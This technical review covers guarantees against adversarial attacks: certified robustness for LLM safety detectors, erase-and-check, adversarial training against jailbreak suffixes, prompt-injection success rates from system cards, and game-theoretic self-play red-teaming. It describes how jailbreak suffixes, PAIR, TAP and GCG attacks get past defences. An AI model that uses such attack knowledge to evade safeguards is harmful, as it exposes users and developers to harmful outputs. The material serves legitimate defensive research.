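Smaller samples save time but give less precise estimates. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tested networks on a fixed set of 2,500 pictures, a quarter of the test set, and reported accuracies about half a point higher than RobustBench's. Hoeffding's margin for a sample that size is 2.7 points, so a half-point difference is unsurprising.

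### Sampling attacks instead of inputs

The same statistics give a much weaker guarantee when a defender samples attacks. If 1,000 random members of an input's attack set all fail to fool the model, then with 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of the set would fool it. This bound is useful if the changes come from random noise, but an attacker needs only one success. An attack set with whole-number shifts of up to 8 in each of 3,072 colour values has about $10^{3780}$ members, and 0.3% of that is more than $10^{3777}$.

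Successful attacks can also be extremely rare yet easy to find. Suppose a linear model's correct class leads by 307, and an attacker can raise or lower that lead by 1 through each of the input's 3,072 values. The best attack lowers the lead by 3,072, ten times the amount needed. But if the attacker chooses each direction at random, most of the changes cancel out. By Hoeffding's inequality, fewer than one in four million random attacks lower the lead by 307 or more. A defender who tried a million random attacks would probably find none that succeed, while an attacker who follows the gradient would succeed on the first attempt.

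The verification competition has tested this approach. The tool SobolBox samples points spread across the input set, searches further around the most extreme results, and concludes that a property holds if the range of outputs it has found includes no violation. Its developer describes these conclusions as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025, 1,122 of them were counted as correct under the strict rules. When the organisers also accepted counterexamples that missed the required output by up to a millionth, 382 of these 1,122 were counted as wrong, but none of α,β-CROWN's 1,493 proofs were.

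## Worst-case bounds for fixed language models

Certificates exist for language models, but they cover much less than those for image classifiers. The best-developed ones apply to safety detectors, which label requests as safe or harmful. They prove that a detector will still flag a harmful request after an attacker replaces a few tokens, but they do not limit what the language model writes in reply.

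A language model reads a sequence of tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. It draws one, adds it to the text and repeats, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The weights and the rule for drawing tokens are fixed, and the attacker controls some or all of the prompt. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants a reply that the developer trained the model not to give. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads while doing a task for the user.

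A common attack set for jailbreaks consists of the original request followed by any 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are $128{,}000^{20}$ such suffixes, or about $10^{102}$. The set of pictures within 8/255 of a CIFAR-10 picture is even larger, at about $10^{3780}$, but nearby pictures usually get similar scores. Replacing one token can change a model's reply completely, so methods such as SortNet, which rely on small changes having small effects, are of little use here.

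The loss is different too. A picture has one right label, but a request has many acceptable replies and many harmful ones, so someone or something has to judge each reply. The judge may be a person, another language model or a list of phrases. Write $J(y) = 1$ if the judge calls reply $y$ harmful and $J(y) = 0$ otherwise. The worst-case harm of a fixed model $p_\theta$ on request $x$ is then

$$\max_{x' \in A(x)} \Pr_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')}\big[J(y) = 1\big]$$

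The attack set is finite, so some prompt attains this maximum. The maximum is a probability per draw, so an attacker who can resubmit the prompt has a higher chance of succeeding at least once.

### Safety detectors as two-class classifiers

The two-class theory applies to a safety detector that computes a score $s(x)$ and flags a request if the score exceeds a threshold $t$. The margin on an attacked harmful request $x'$ is $s(x') - t$. An attacker who minimizes the margin over the attack set will find a miss if one exists, apart from ties. The average worst-case logistic loss, divided by ln 2, is an upper bound on the share of harmful requests that an attacker can get past the detector. If the system refuses everything the detector flags, it is also an upper bound on the share that can lead to a harmful reply.

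Both arguments concern single outputs, so they apply to tokens as well as pixels. The theorems on adversarial consistency do not automatically carry over to tokens, because Frank and Niles-Weed proved them for attackers who move points a limited distance in ordinary space.

Unlike small changes to pictures, small changes to text can also change the correct label. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after every pixel shifts by 8/255, but a harmful request can become safe when the attacker replaces two words or adds an instruction not to answer. Chen and colleagues use this to show that if removing the information in two tokens is enough to remove the harmful meaning, a detector that labels requests by their meaning cannot keep flagging the request after every possible change to two tokens.

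### Why the likelihood of one reply is a poor measure of harm

In many attacks on generated text, the attacker picks one harmful reply $y^*$ in advance and looks for the prompt $x'$ that makes it most likely, rather than maximising judged harm. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, write this search as minimising $-\ln p_\theta(y^* \mid x')$ over all suffixes of a given length.

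This objective lacks order agreement with judged harm. Suppose the attack set contains two prompts, and the model's replies to them have these probabilities:

| | Chosen harmful reply | Other harmful replies | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5% | 0% | 95% |
| Prompt 2 | 1% | 60% | 39% |

An attacker who maximises the likelihood of the chosen reply submits prompt 1, which leads to harm 5% of the time, even though prompt 2 leads to harm 61% of the time. Cross-entropy with many classes fails for a similar reason.

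If the judge would call $y^*$ harmful, the probability of a harmful reply to $x'$ is at least $p_\theta(y^* \mid x')$. A high likelihood therefore proves that the model is vulnerable. Even if the likelihood of $y^*$ is low across the whole attack set, other harmful replies may still be likely.

The defender's usual training loss, by contrast, gives an upper bound on the probability of harm. In adversarial training as Fu and colleagues describe it, the defender picks one harmless reply $y^b$, typically a refusal, and minimises $L = -\ln p_\theta(y^b \mid x')$ on the attacked prompts $x'$. Since the model gives this reply with probability $e^{-L}$, the probability of harm at $x'$ is at most $1 - e^{-L}$. To bound the worst case, the defender would need the largest $L$ over the attack set, but the attacker used in training maximises the likelihood of a harmful reply and may return a different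 prompt.

Even the true maximum of $L$ would rarely give a useful bound, because there are many ways to refuse. If a particular refusal has 50 tokens and the model gives each token a probability of 90%, the whole refusal has a probability of 0.5%. The bound on harm is then 99.5%, although the model might refuse every time in slightly different words.

Certificates designed for classifiers have the same difficulty with multiple good answers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes this problem for attackers who tamper with training data. If a model normally starts its reply with "You", a classifier's certificate counts every other first word as a failure, even though many would be harmless. Each token also changes the probabilities of all later ones, so certifying one token guarantees little about the rest.

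Chen and colleagues consider three things a defender could certify: that a detector flags the request, that the reply does not open with a particular word, and that a judge would call the reply safe. A guarantee about the opening word covers only attacks that depend on that word. The defender wants a guarantee about the judge's verdict, and the same mathematics applies to it, but the bounds are too weak to be practical. Chen and colleagues therefore certify detectors.

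### What attackers found on defended models

Chen and colleagues first measured how well seven defences withstand an attacker who knows everything about them. They used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test collection, and allowed the attacker 20 extra tokens. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model still refused.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
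| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter for improbable text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Example refusals in the prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimised safety text in the prompt | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Random replacement of tokens | 82 | 86 | 82 |
| Random masking of tokens | 86 | 88 | 80 |
| SmoothLLM (random changes to characters) | 62 | 68 | 64 |

The four deterministic defences had looked strong, with refusal rates of 70% to 100%, when the same attack made its suffixes for the undefended models. Some other attacks did better even without knowing the defence, and one cut Vicuna's refusal rate with the filter for improbable text to 24%. Fifty requests are enough to show how weak these defences are against an adaptive attacker. If the requests are a random sample and a defence fails on all 50, then with 95% confidence it would hold for at most 5.8% of such requests.

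These figures measure refusals, not harm. A program counted any reply that contained one of ten fixed phrases as a refusal. It therefore counted a rambling but harmless reply as a successful attack, and a reply that apologised and then complied as a refusal.

Chen and colleagues regard the 62% to 88% for the randomised defences as a loose upper limit. They expect the true figures to be much lower, because twenty free tokens are enough to change what a request means, and they think the noise mainly disrupted the attacker's search. Results from other attacks support their caution. Under an attack that uses long, natural-looking text, Vicuna refused 66% of requests with no defence, but only 16% with random replacement and 30% with random masking.

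### A certificate from a knapsack problem

For a lower limit, Chen and colleagues use the idea behind Gaussian smoothing, with random changes to tokens in place of noise on pixels. Let $p(z \mid x)$ be the probability that the noise turns prompt $x$ into text $z$. Let $f(z)$ be the detector's output on $z$, between 0 for safe and 1 for harmful. The smoothed score is

$$g(x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, f(z)$$

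and the system flags $x$ if $g(x)$ is at least some threshold $\tau$. The defender can estimate $g(x)$ by sampling noisy copies of a known request, but cannot do this for every altered prompt $x'$. The certificate instead gives the lowest $g(x')$ that any detector with the measured $g(x)$ could have.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C. The noise keeps each token with probability 60% and changes it to each of the other two with probability 20%. The attacker replaces one A in the request with B. Only the noisy token at that position matters, because the rest of the text gets the same noise either way.

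| Noisy token | Probability from the original | Probability from the altered prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |

Suppose the measured score $g(x)$ is 0.9. The worst detector for the defender reaches this score by flagging texts that are likely to come from the original and unlikely to come from the altered prompt. It therefore fills its quota of 0.9 in order of increasing ratio:

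1. Flagging every text with A uses 0.6 of the quota and adds 0.2 to $g(x')$.
2. Flagging every text with C uses another 0.2 and adds 0.2.
3. The remaining 0.1 has to come from texts with B. This is half of their probability under the original, so it adds half of 0.6, or 0.3.

The total is 0.7, so every detector with $g(x) = 0.9$ has $g(x') \ge 0.7$. This is a fractional knapsack problem, like packing divisible goods into a bag of limited capacity. Filling the quota from the lowest ratio up minimizes $g(x')$, because moving any of it to a text with a higher ratio would raise $g(x')$. The bound is the best possible from $g(x)$ alone, since the three steps describe a detector that attains it.

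If the attacker replaces two tokens, the noisy tokens at those positions have nine possible combinations, and the same procedure gives a lower limit of 0.46. With a threshold of 0.5, the request is certified against one replacement but not two, so its certified radius is 1. Every set of two replacements gives the same table of probabilities, so the defender doesn't need to search over altered prompts.

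Random masking gives a simpler formula. Suppose the noise replaces each token with a blank with probability $\beta$, and the attacker changes $k$ tokens. If all $k$ positions are blank, which has probability $\beta^k$, the two prompts produce identical noisy texts. Otherwise, the noisy text still contains a token that only one of the prompts could have produced. In the worst case, all the detector's correct answers on those texts are useless for the altered prompt, so

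$$g(x') \;\ge\; g(x) - (1 - \beta^k)$$

With 10% masking and two changed tokens, the score this guarantees is at most 0.01, even if the detector flags every noisy copy of the original. Random replacement gives nearly the same guarantee when the vocabulary is large, because the noise almost never produces the attacker's token.

### Certified radii of two and six tokens

Because these scores are so low, a certificate needs a very low threshold. Chen and colleagues use 0.000046, so the system flags a request if about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks harmful. They chose this value using harmless prompts. When none of 100,000 noisy copies of a prompt looked harmful, they could be 99% confident that its score was below 0.000046. These tests do not show how often the system would flag other harmless prompts.

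The table shows how the average certified radius depends on the threshold, for three detectors and 10% noise.

| Threshold | Random masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With this threshold, the certificate guarantees only that a noisy copy of an altered prompt within the certified radius looks harmful with a probability of at least 0.0046%. A defender who checks a single copy could miss the altered prompt almost every time. At that rate, the defender would have to check about 65,000 copies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that looks harmful.

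At the lowest threshold, the detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens under random replacement. The radii for the three smaller models were between 1.02 and 1.86. Each certificate used a million noisy copies. The 99% confidence level applies to each request separately, not to all 50 together. Computing all the certificates took about two weeks on eight data-centre graphics processors.

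A detector that follows the meaning could not certify a radius much larger than 2 on these short requests, because the harmful meaning survives an average of 2.12 arbitrary replacements, according to Chen and colleagues' annotation. In one variant, GPT-4o first tried to restore each noisy text before a detector based on Llama-3-8B classified it. The average certified radius under random masking then rose to 2.76, above the annotated limit. After that many replacements, the detector is still guaranteed to flag the request, but the request may no longer be harmful.

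The certified radius falls further short of the annotated limit on longer requests. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the limit rose to 14.6 tokens, but the certified radius reached only 6.62 under random replacement with 25% noise. Most of this gap comes from the noise. As requests get longer, the noise becomes more likely to destroy words the detector needs.

In the suffix setting, the average radius for the detector based on Llama-3-8B was 6.41 tokens under random replacement and 6.57 under random masking. The system leaves the first ten tokens of the request unchanged, adds padding at the end, and applies 25% noise to everything after them. The radius counts replacements in this noisy region, so it is not a guarantee against every suffix of up to six tokens. A certificate for six replacements among 20 positions would cover about $10^{35}$ suffixes without testing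 each one, but an attacker who fills all 20 positions can choose from $10^{102}$.

The certificates also do not cover inserted or deleted tokens, and they are too small to cover long prompts that an attacker writes from scratch. They hold for one detector with one kind of noise and one threshold, and do not apply to the replies of the model behind it.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) offers a different kind of certificate for SmoothLLM. It fits a curve to how quickly attacks stop working as the defence changes more characters, then uses the curve to calculate a probability that the defence succeeds. The fitted values depend on the model and the attack, and a new attack may follow a different curve. The result is therefore a forecast for attacks like those already measured, not a worst-case bound over an attack set.

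### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check, introduced by Kumar and colleagues in 2023, is a simpler method that certifies against added suffixes without noise. It runs a safety filter on the prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to $k$ tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

If the filter flags a harmful request and an attacker appends a suffix of at most $k$ tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request, so the system still rejects the prompt. The proof covers every such suffix, and checking a prompt with $k = 20$ takes only 21 runs of the filter.

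The guarantee depends on how many unaltered harmful requests the filter catches. If the filter flags 90% of them, the system rejects at least 90% under attack, but the proof doesn't cover the other 10%. The guarantee also fails if the attacker changes a single token of the request itself, because no shortened version then matches the original.

False alarms become more common because a harmless prompt has to pass every check. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of texts and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. In practice, the shortened versions resemble each other, so the increase is probably smaller. Some rejections follow from the proof. For example, a harmful request followed by "do not answer this" may be harmless as a whole, but the system has to reject it. For this reason, Chen and colleagues warn that a very large radius against suffixes is not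 necessarily a good sign.

The method can also handle tokens inserted anywhere, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. For a 40-token prompt with up to five inserted tokens, the filter would have to check about 760,000 versions.

### Does training on short suffixes protect against long ones?

Fu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can defend against suffixes of length $M$ by using training suffixes whose length grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$. Shorter suffixes reduce training time, which for Vicuna-7B was 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token ones.

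Their theorem concerns a much simpler model, a single linear attention layer that learns from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains $N$ input-answer pairs, followed by a new input whose answer the model has to predict. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, and each answer is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights that change from prompt to prompt. The attacker adds $M$ more examples at the end and can move the input in each added example by a limited distance to increase the squared error of the prediction.

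Fu and colleagues train the model on an upper bound of its worst-case loss, because the exact maximum is too hard to analyse. Let the suffix length be $M_{\text{train}}$ during training and $M_{\text{test}}$ during the attack. Under some further conditions, the expected worst-case squared error is at most of the order

$$d + \frac{d^2}{N} + N^2 \left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^4$$

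If the attack becomes four times as long, doubling the training length keeps the last term of the bound the same. Short training suffixes are enough in this sense, but longer ones give a better bound. Against an attack with 100 added examples, training with 100 makes the last term 10,000 times smaller than training with 10.

The bound is also too high to show that the trained model does better than a model that ignores the prompt and always predicts zero. If the $d$ numbers in each input are independent with variance 1, always predicting zero gives an expected loss of $d/2$ under every attack, while the exact bound in the theorem is never below $2d$. The theorem does limit how quickly the error can grow with the length of the attack.

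The experiments on real models support part of the conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained five models with suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens, using a language model to judge the replies. When the test used the same attack as the training, the attack's success rate had a correlation above 0.7 with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models. Any ratio that rises with the test length and falls with the training length would probably correlate too, so this result does not show that the square root is the right form.

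Results for other attacks were mixed. For Llama-3-8B, the correlations for four other suffix attacks were between −0.12 and 0.26, and none was statistically significant. Fu and colleagues note that for two of these attacks, training had reduced the success rate to nearly zero in most cases, which left little variation to correlate. The length of the training suffixes also did not predict protection against PAIR, which does not use suffixes. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell from 84% to 42% after training with 20-token suffixes, but only to 55% with 50-token ones.

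Short suffixes therefore look like a sensible way to save computation when the expected attack resembles the one used in training. The theorem gives no guarantee for real models, since it bounds the squared error of a linear model, not the probability of a harmful reply.

### Attack rates in system cards

Developers of the large commercial models publish attack results instead of certificates, in the reports that accompany new models, called system cards. The figures below are for prompt injections against Anthropic's Claude models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the Opus 4.8 coding figures from a later VentureBeat article. The rest come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

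| Model and setting | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, test by the security firm Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, no safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
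| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |

The rates rise steeply with the number of attempts, but less steeply than in the retry calculation for independent draws. If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time, instead of 63%. Some scenarios are evidently much harder to attack than others.

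All these figures are only upper bounds on robustness. Because attackers succeeded in 57.1% of the graphical-interface tests with safeguards, Opus 4.6 withstands a 200-attempt attacker in at most 42.9% of them. A better attacker could lower that share, and the table gives no lower bound above zero.

The coding results show that a low attack success rate is hard to interpret. The rate was 0% after 200 attempts against Opus 4.6, but 7.03% after one attempt against the newer Opus 4.8. The newer model may be weaker in this setting, or its testers may have used a stronger attack, in which case the earlier 0% mostly reflected the limits of the attack.

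Attacks on Opus 5 also had a success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios. If these scenarios are a random sample, then with 95% confidence, the same attackers would succeed in at most 2.3% of similar ones. This bound does not apply to new attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Its adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

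## Equilibrium and deterrence guarantees for language models, and what they assume about the attacker

Attack tests give only upper limits on a language model's robustness, and certificates cover only a few changed tokens. Some researchers use game theory to look for stronger guarantees. They assign payoffs to the attacker and the defender and prove how the defender fares when both sides play well. Such a proof can cover every prompt, but it relies on assumptions about the attacker or about how training ends.

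### A safety theorem for self-play

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduce Self-RedTeam, a method that trains one language model in two roles. As the attacker, the model rewrites a request into a prompt meant to get past the safeguards. As the defender, it answers that prompt. A second model judges the exchange, and the result is used to train both roles.

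The game behind it is zero-sum. An unsafe reply earns the defender −1. A safe reply earns between 0 and 1, with 0 for a plain refusal. The attacker earns the same amount with the sign reversed. The theorem states that if the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, so that neither player can gain by changing alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the defender's equilibrium policy gives an unsafe reply to some prompt $x_0$.
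2. An attacker who always sends $x_0$ holds the defender's reward at −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the equilibrium reward is −1.
3. A defender who refuses everything would earn at least 0 against that attacker. The defender could therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

The conclusion extends to prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends, because step 2 only requires that an attacker could send them.

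### What the proof needs

The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but language models usually sample their replies. With sampling, the same argument shows only that the expected reward on every prompt is at least 0.

Suppose there are two prompts, and the best possible reply to the first is a refusal, worth 0. The attacker always sends the first prompt, and the defender refuses it. If sent the second prompt, the defender would give a safe and helpful reply worth 1 half the time and an unsafe reply worth −1 the other half. The expected reward is 0 for either prompt, so the attacker gains nothing by switching, and the defender gains nothing by improving replies to a prompt the attacker never sends. These strategies are therefore an equilibrium, even though the second prompt would produce an unsafe reply half the time.

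If the equilibrium reward is $V$, the probability of an unsafe reply to any prompt is at most $(1 - V)/2$. The theorem's premises guarantee only $V \ge 0$, which allows the 50% probability in the example. An equilibrium reward of 0.9 would lower the limit to 5%.

Step 3 requires the defender to be allowed to refuse everything. During training, Liu and colleagues penalise refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything is useless. In an appendix on the theorem's scope, they describe a restricted game in which the defender may not refuse harmless requests, and state that the theorem applies unchanged. But this restriction rules out refusing everything, which step 3 relies on. The proof can be repaired if some other allowed policy answers every prompt safely, and that policy must separate harmful from harmless requests without a mistake. The theorem then shows that if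 such a policy exists, an equilibrium defender is also safe, at least when replies are fixed.

The appendix also restricts the attacker, and claims safety only against the attackers it allows. Step 2 works only if the attacker can send the same prompt every time. If the rules forced attackers to send harmless prompts half the time, a reward of 1 on those prompts could offset a reward of −1 on the harmful ones.

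"Safe" also means safe according to the judge. The attacker earns nothing for a harmful reply that the judge passes, so even perfect play would not eliminate such replies. Liu and colleagues checked whether their gains depended on the judge, a model called WildGuard. When they trained with a different judge, the results improved further on 8 of 11 measures. This suggests the average gains are real, but a worst-case guarantee would need a judge that never passes a harmful reply.

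Finally, the players have to reach an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training converges to one. An approximate equilibrium would be enough. If neither player could gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching strategies, the defender's reward on every prompt would be at least $-2\epsilon$. With fixed replies and $\epsilon$ below ½, that still rules out a reward of −1. But measuring $\epsilon$ requires knowing how much the best possible attacker could gain, and finding that attacker is the search problem the theorem was supposed to avoid.

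The trained models are evidently not at such an equilibrium with all the premises met. With sampling switched off, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful replies to 37.2% of the adversarial requests in WildJailbreak, a public test collection, down from 74.2% before training. The same model trained against a fixed set of attacks failed on 50.5%, so training against a changing attacker did help.

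### Freezing the defender

A defender who has reached equilibrium can stop adapting without losing its guarantee. Liu and colleagues warn that fixing either player "nullifies the safety guarantee", which is true during training. But in a zero-sum game, the attacker can lower the defender's reward only by raising its own, and at equilibrium no attacker can do that by switching strategies. A developer could therefore freeze the equilibrium policy and publish it, and the policy's expected reward would stay at or above $V$ against every attacker in the game, which is the min-max guarantee of a defender who commits first.

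A policy frozen before training reaches equilibrium lacks this protection. In the two-by-two game with two models and two attacks, the equilibrium defender plays model 1 with probability 2/3 and keeps the loss at −1/3. If training stops when that probability is 0.9, an attacker who knows the probability can raise the loss to −0.1. The developer cannot tell from a good record against the training attacker whether the frozen policy is an equilibrium policy, because that attacker may have missed the best response.

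### The case for separate payoffs

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that a zero-sum payoff gives the attacker the wrong incentive. Their defender should answer harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information. Under a zero-sum payoff, the attacker wins whenever the defender fails, so it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither an answer nor a deflection.

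They therefore swap the goals. On a harmful request, the attacker wants a compliant answer, and on a harmless one it wants a deflection. With simple scores in place of their judge's comparisons, the payoffs on a harmful request look like this:

| Reply | Defender | Attacker, zero-sum | Attacker, swapped goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

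The zero-sum attacker gains as much from gibberish as from a harmful answer, while the other attacker has an incentive to seek harmful answers. The objection is weaker against Self-RedTeam's own reward. If its judge labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, the attacker earns less from gibberish than from a harmful answer.

The method, AdvGame, also trains two separate models. Paulus and colleagues object to shared weights because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is already unsafe as a defender. Sharing weights can also make the game less clearly defined. A third paper, *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives the attacker one minus the defender's reward and writes the training objective as a weighted sum of the two rewards, maximised over one set of model weights. With equal weighting, that sum is always 1, whatever the model does. If the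 attacker's reward counts for less, the sum is highest when attacks fail, which can happen because the attacker is weak or because the defender is strong. The algorithm therefore has to keep the two roles' learning signals separate. Refusal earns the defender's top reward, so a defender that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful goals used for training.

Paulus and colleagues tested their defenders with three attacks adapted to each model. PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite readable prompts, while GCG uses gradients to build suffixes that are usually unreadable. The table gives success rates in percent.

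| Model | Training | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none added | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 |
| | AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none added | 42.5 | 49.0 | 42.8 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 23.7 | 34.5 | 25.3 |
| | AdvGame | 9.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 |

AdvGame does much better against readable attacks and about the same against GCG. Paulus and colleagues targeted readable attacks, and a penalty keeps their training attacker's prompts close to ordinary text. As the Llama model became safer, it also refused more harmless requests. It answered 69.9% of a set written to resemble jailbreaks, down from 98.8%.

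The rates also depend on the test. For Self-RedTeam on the same Qwen model, Liu and colleagues report a PAIR success rate of 18.5%, half the figure in the table.

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in several ways, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the payoffs. The next table shows how often stored attacks from two collections succeed against the Qwen model.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
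|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 |
| AdvGame with numerical scores and a different learning algorithm | 14.9 | 22.3 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| AdvGame, attacker not trained to jailbreak | 5.1 | 16.6 |
| AdvGame, judge scores each reply separately | 14.1 | 30.8 |
| AdvGame, no averaging of recent weights | 19.9 | 49.5 |

The variant in the second row is the closest to Self-RedTeam, but it uses different payoffs and separate models. It does less than two points better on HarmBench. Comparing replies in pairs and generating training text from averaged weights each made a larger difference. The experiments support AdvGame as a training recipe, but they don't isolate the effect of making the game non-zero-sum.

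### When the attacker's payoff is not the defender's loss

Training a model with a non-zero-sum game may produce a better model than training it with a zero-sum game, but the equilibrium gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose a company chooses between two models, and an attacker then chooses whether to use the model to write spam or to steal data. Each cell gives the company's loss, followed by the attacker's gain.

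| | Spam | Data theft |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1, 5 | 10, 4 |
| Model 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 3 |

The attacker responds to either model with spam, so the company deploys model 1 and expects a loss of 1. If the company has misjudged the attacker and data theft is really worth 6 to them, the loss is 10. If theft is worth exactly 5, the attacker is indifferent, and the loss is 1 or 10 depending on how they break the tie. An analyst who ignores the attacker's gains and looks only at the largest loss in each row would choose model 2, because its loss is 3 whatever the attacker wants.

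The equilibrium of Paulus and colleagues avoids this problem only in an idealised setting. They show that it is unique when the defender can choose a reply separately for every prompt and knows the original request behind it. The best reply to a prompt then doesn't depend on the attacker's objective. They acknowledge that a real network receives only the attacker's prompt. It also uses the same weights for all prompts, and it learns from the training attacker's prompts, which depend on that attacker's objective.

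Their defender's objective also penalizes moving away from its original model, so unsafe replies keep some probability even at equilibrium. If a safe reply is worth 1 more than an unsafe one, the penalty weight of 0.1 reduces the odds of the unsafe reply by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. That is enough when the original model was undecided, but if an attacker finds a prompt on which the original model gave the unsafe reply 99.99% of the time, the equilibrium model still gives it 31% of the time.

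### Deterring an attacker

A defender may not need to stop every attack if attacking doesn't pay. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model a race to find a flaw in an AI system. The defender commits to a discovery rate $m$ and a repair rate $\mu$. The attacker sees both and chooses a search effort $a$, at a cost of $c$ per unit, which finds the flaw at rate $ra$. The waiting times are random and exponentially distributed, so the attacker wins the race with probability

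$$p = \frac{ra}{ra + m}$$

A successful attack lasts for an average time of $1/\mu$ before the defender repairs the flaw, and the attacker gains $v$ per unit of time. The attacker's expected profit is

$$\frac{v}{\mu} \cdot \frac{ra}{ra + m} - ca$$

Each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before, so the attacker has exactly one best response, and ties do not arise. Setting the derivative to zero gives

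$$a^* = \frac{1}{r}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v r m}{c \mu}} - m\right)$$

or no effort at all if this is negative. The defender deters the attack when $m\mu \ge vr/c$.

If the attacker value is 10, $r$ and $c$ are both 1, the discovery rate is 5 and the repair rate is 2, then both sides of the condition equal 10 and the attacker stays away. Any effort $a > 0$ would yield a profit of $5a/(a+5) - a = -a^2/(a+5)$, which is a loss.

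The defender has bought exactly enough protection for an attacker of value 10. The table shows what happens if the true value is higher.

| True value $v$ | Search effort | Compromise probability | Expected time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 11 | 0.24 | 4.7% | 0.02 |
| 20 | 2.07 | 29% | 0.15 |
| 40 | 5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 90% | 0.45 |

If the defender underestimates the attacker's value by 10%, the attacker is no longer deterred, and if the defender underestimates it by a factor of four, the attacker has an even chance of success. Cutting search costs to a quarter has the same effect as quadrupling the value, because only the ratio $vr/c$ matters. To deter the attacker with value 40, the defender would have to double both rates or quadruple one of them.

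In this model, an attacker who ignores costs can push the compromise probability as close to 100% as they like, so no limit below 100% holds for every attacker. But whatever the attacker wants, the expected time compromised (last column) cannot exceed $1/\mu$, which is 0.5 here. Fast repair therefore gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attacker's payoff.

Deterrence can also cost more than it saves. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, the defender loses 8 per unit of time compromised, and raising the discovery and repair rates costs 1.5 and 2 per unit, respectively. The cheapest plan leaves a compromise probability of one third. These numbers are illustrative, not data from real attacks.

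### Systems that keep changing

Developers repair deployed systems, so they may hope to remove every flaw eventually. Majumdar and Chavan prove that this works for a finite attack set under three conditions. In each round of testing, every attack that still works has a chance of at least $\epsilon$ of being found. The defender fixes every attack found, and no later update undoes a fix. If there are $N$ attacks, the probability that any still works after $t$ rounds is at most

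$$N(1 - \epsilon)^t$$

One attack survives $t$ rounds with probability at most $(1 - \epsilon)^t$, and adding this up over all attacks gives the bound.

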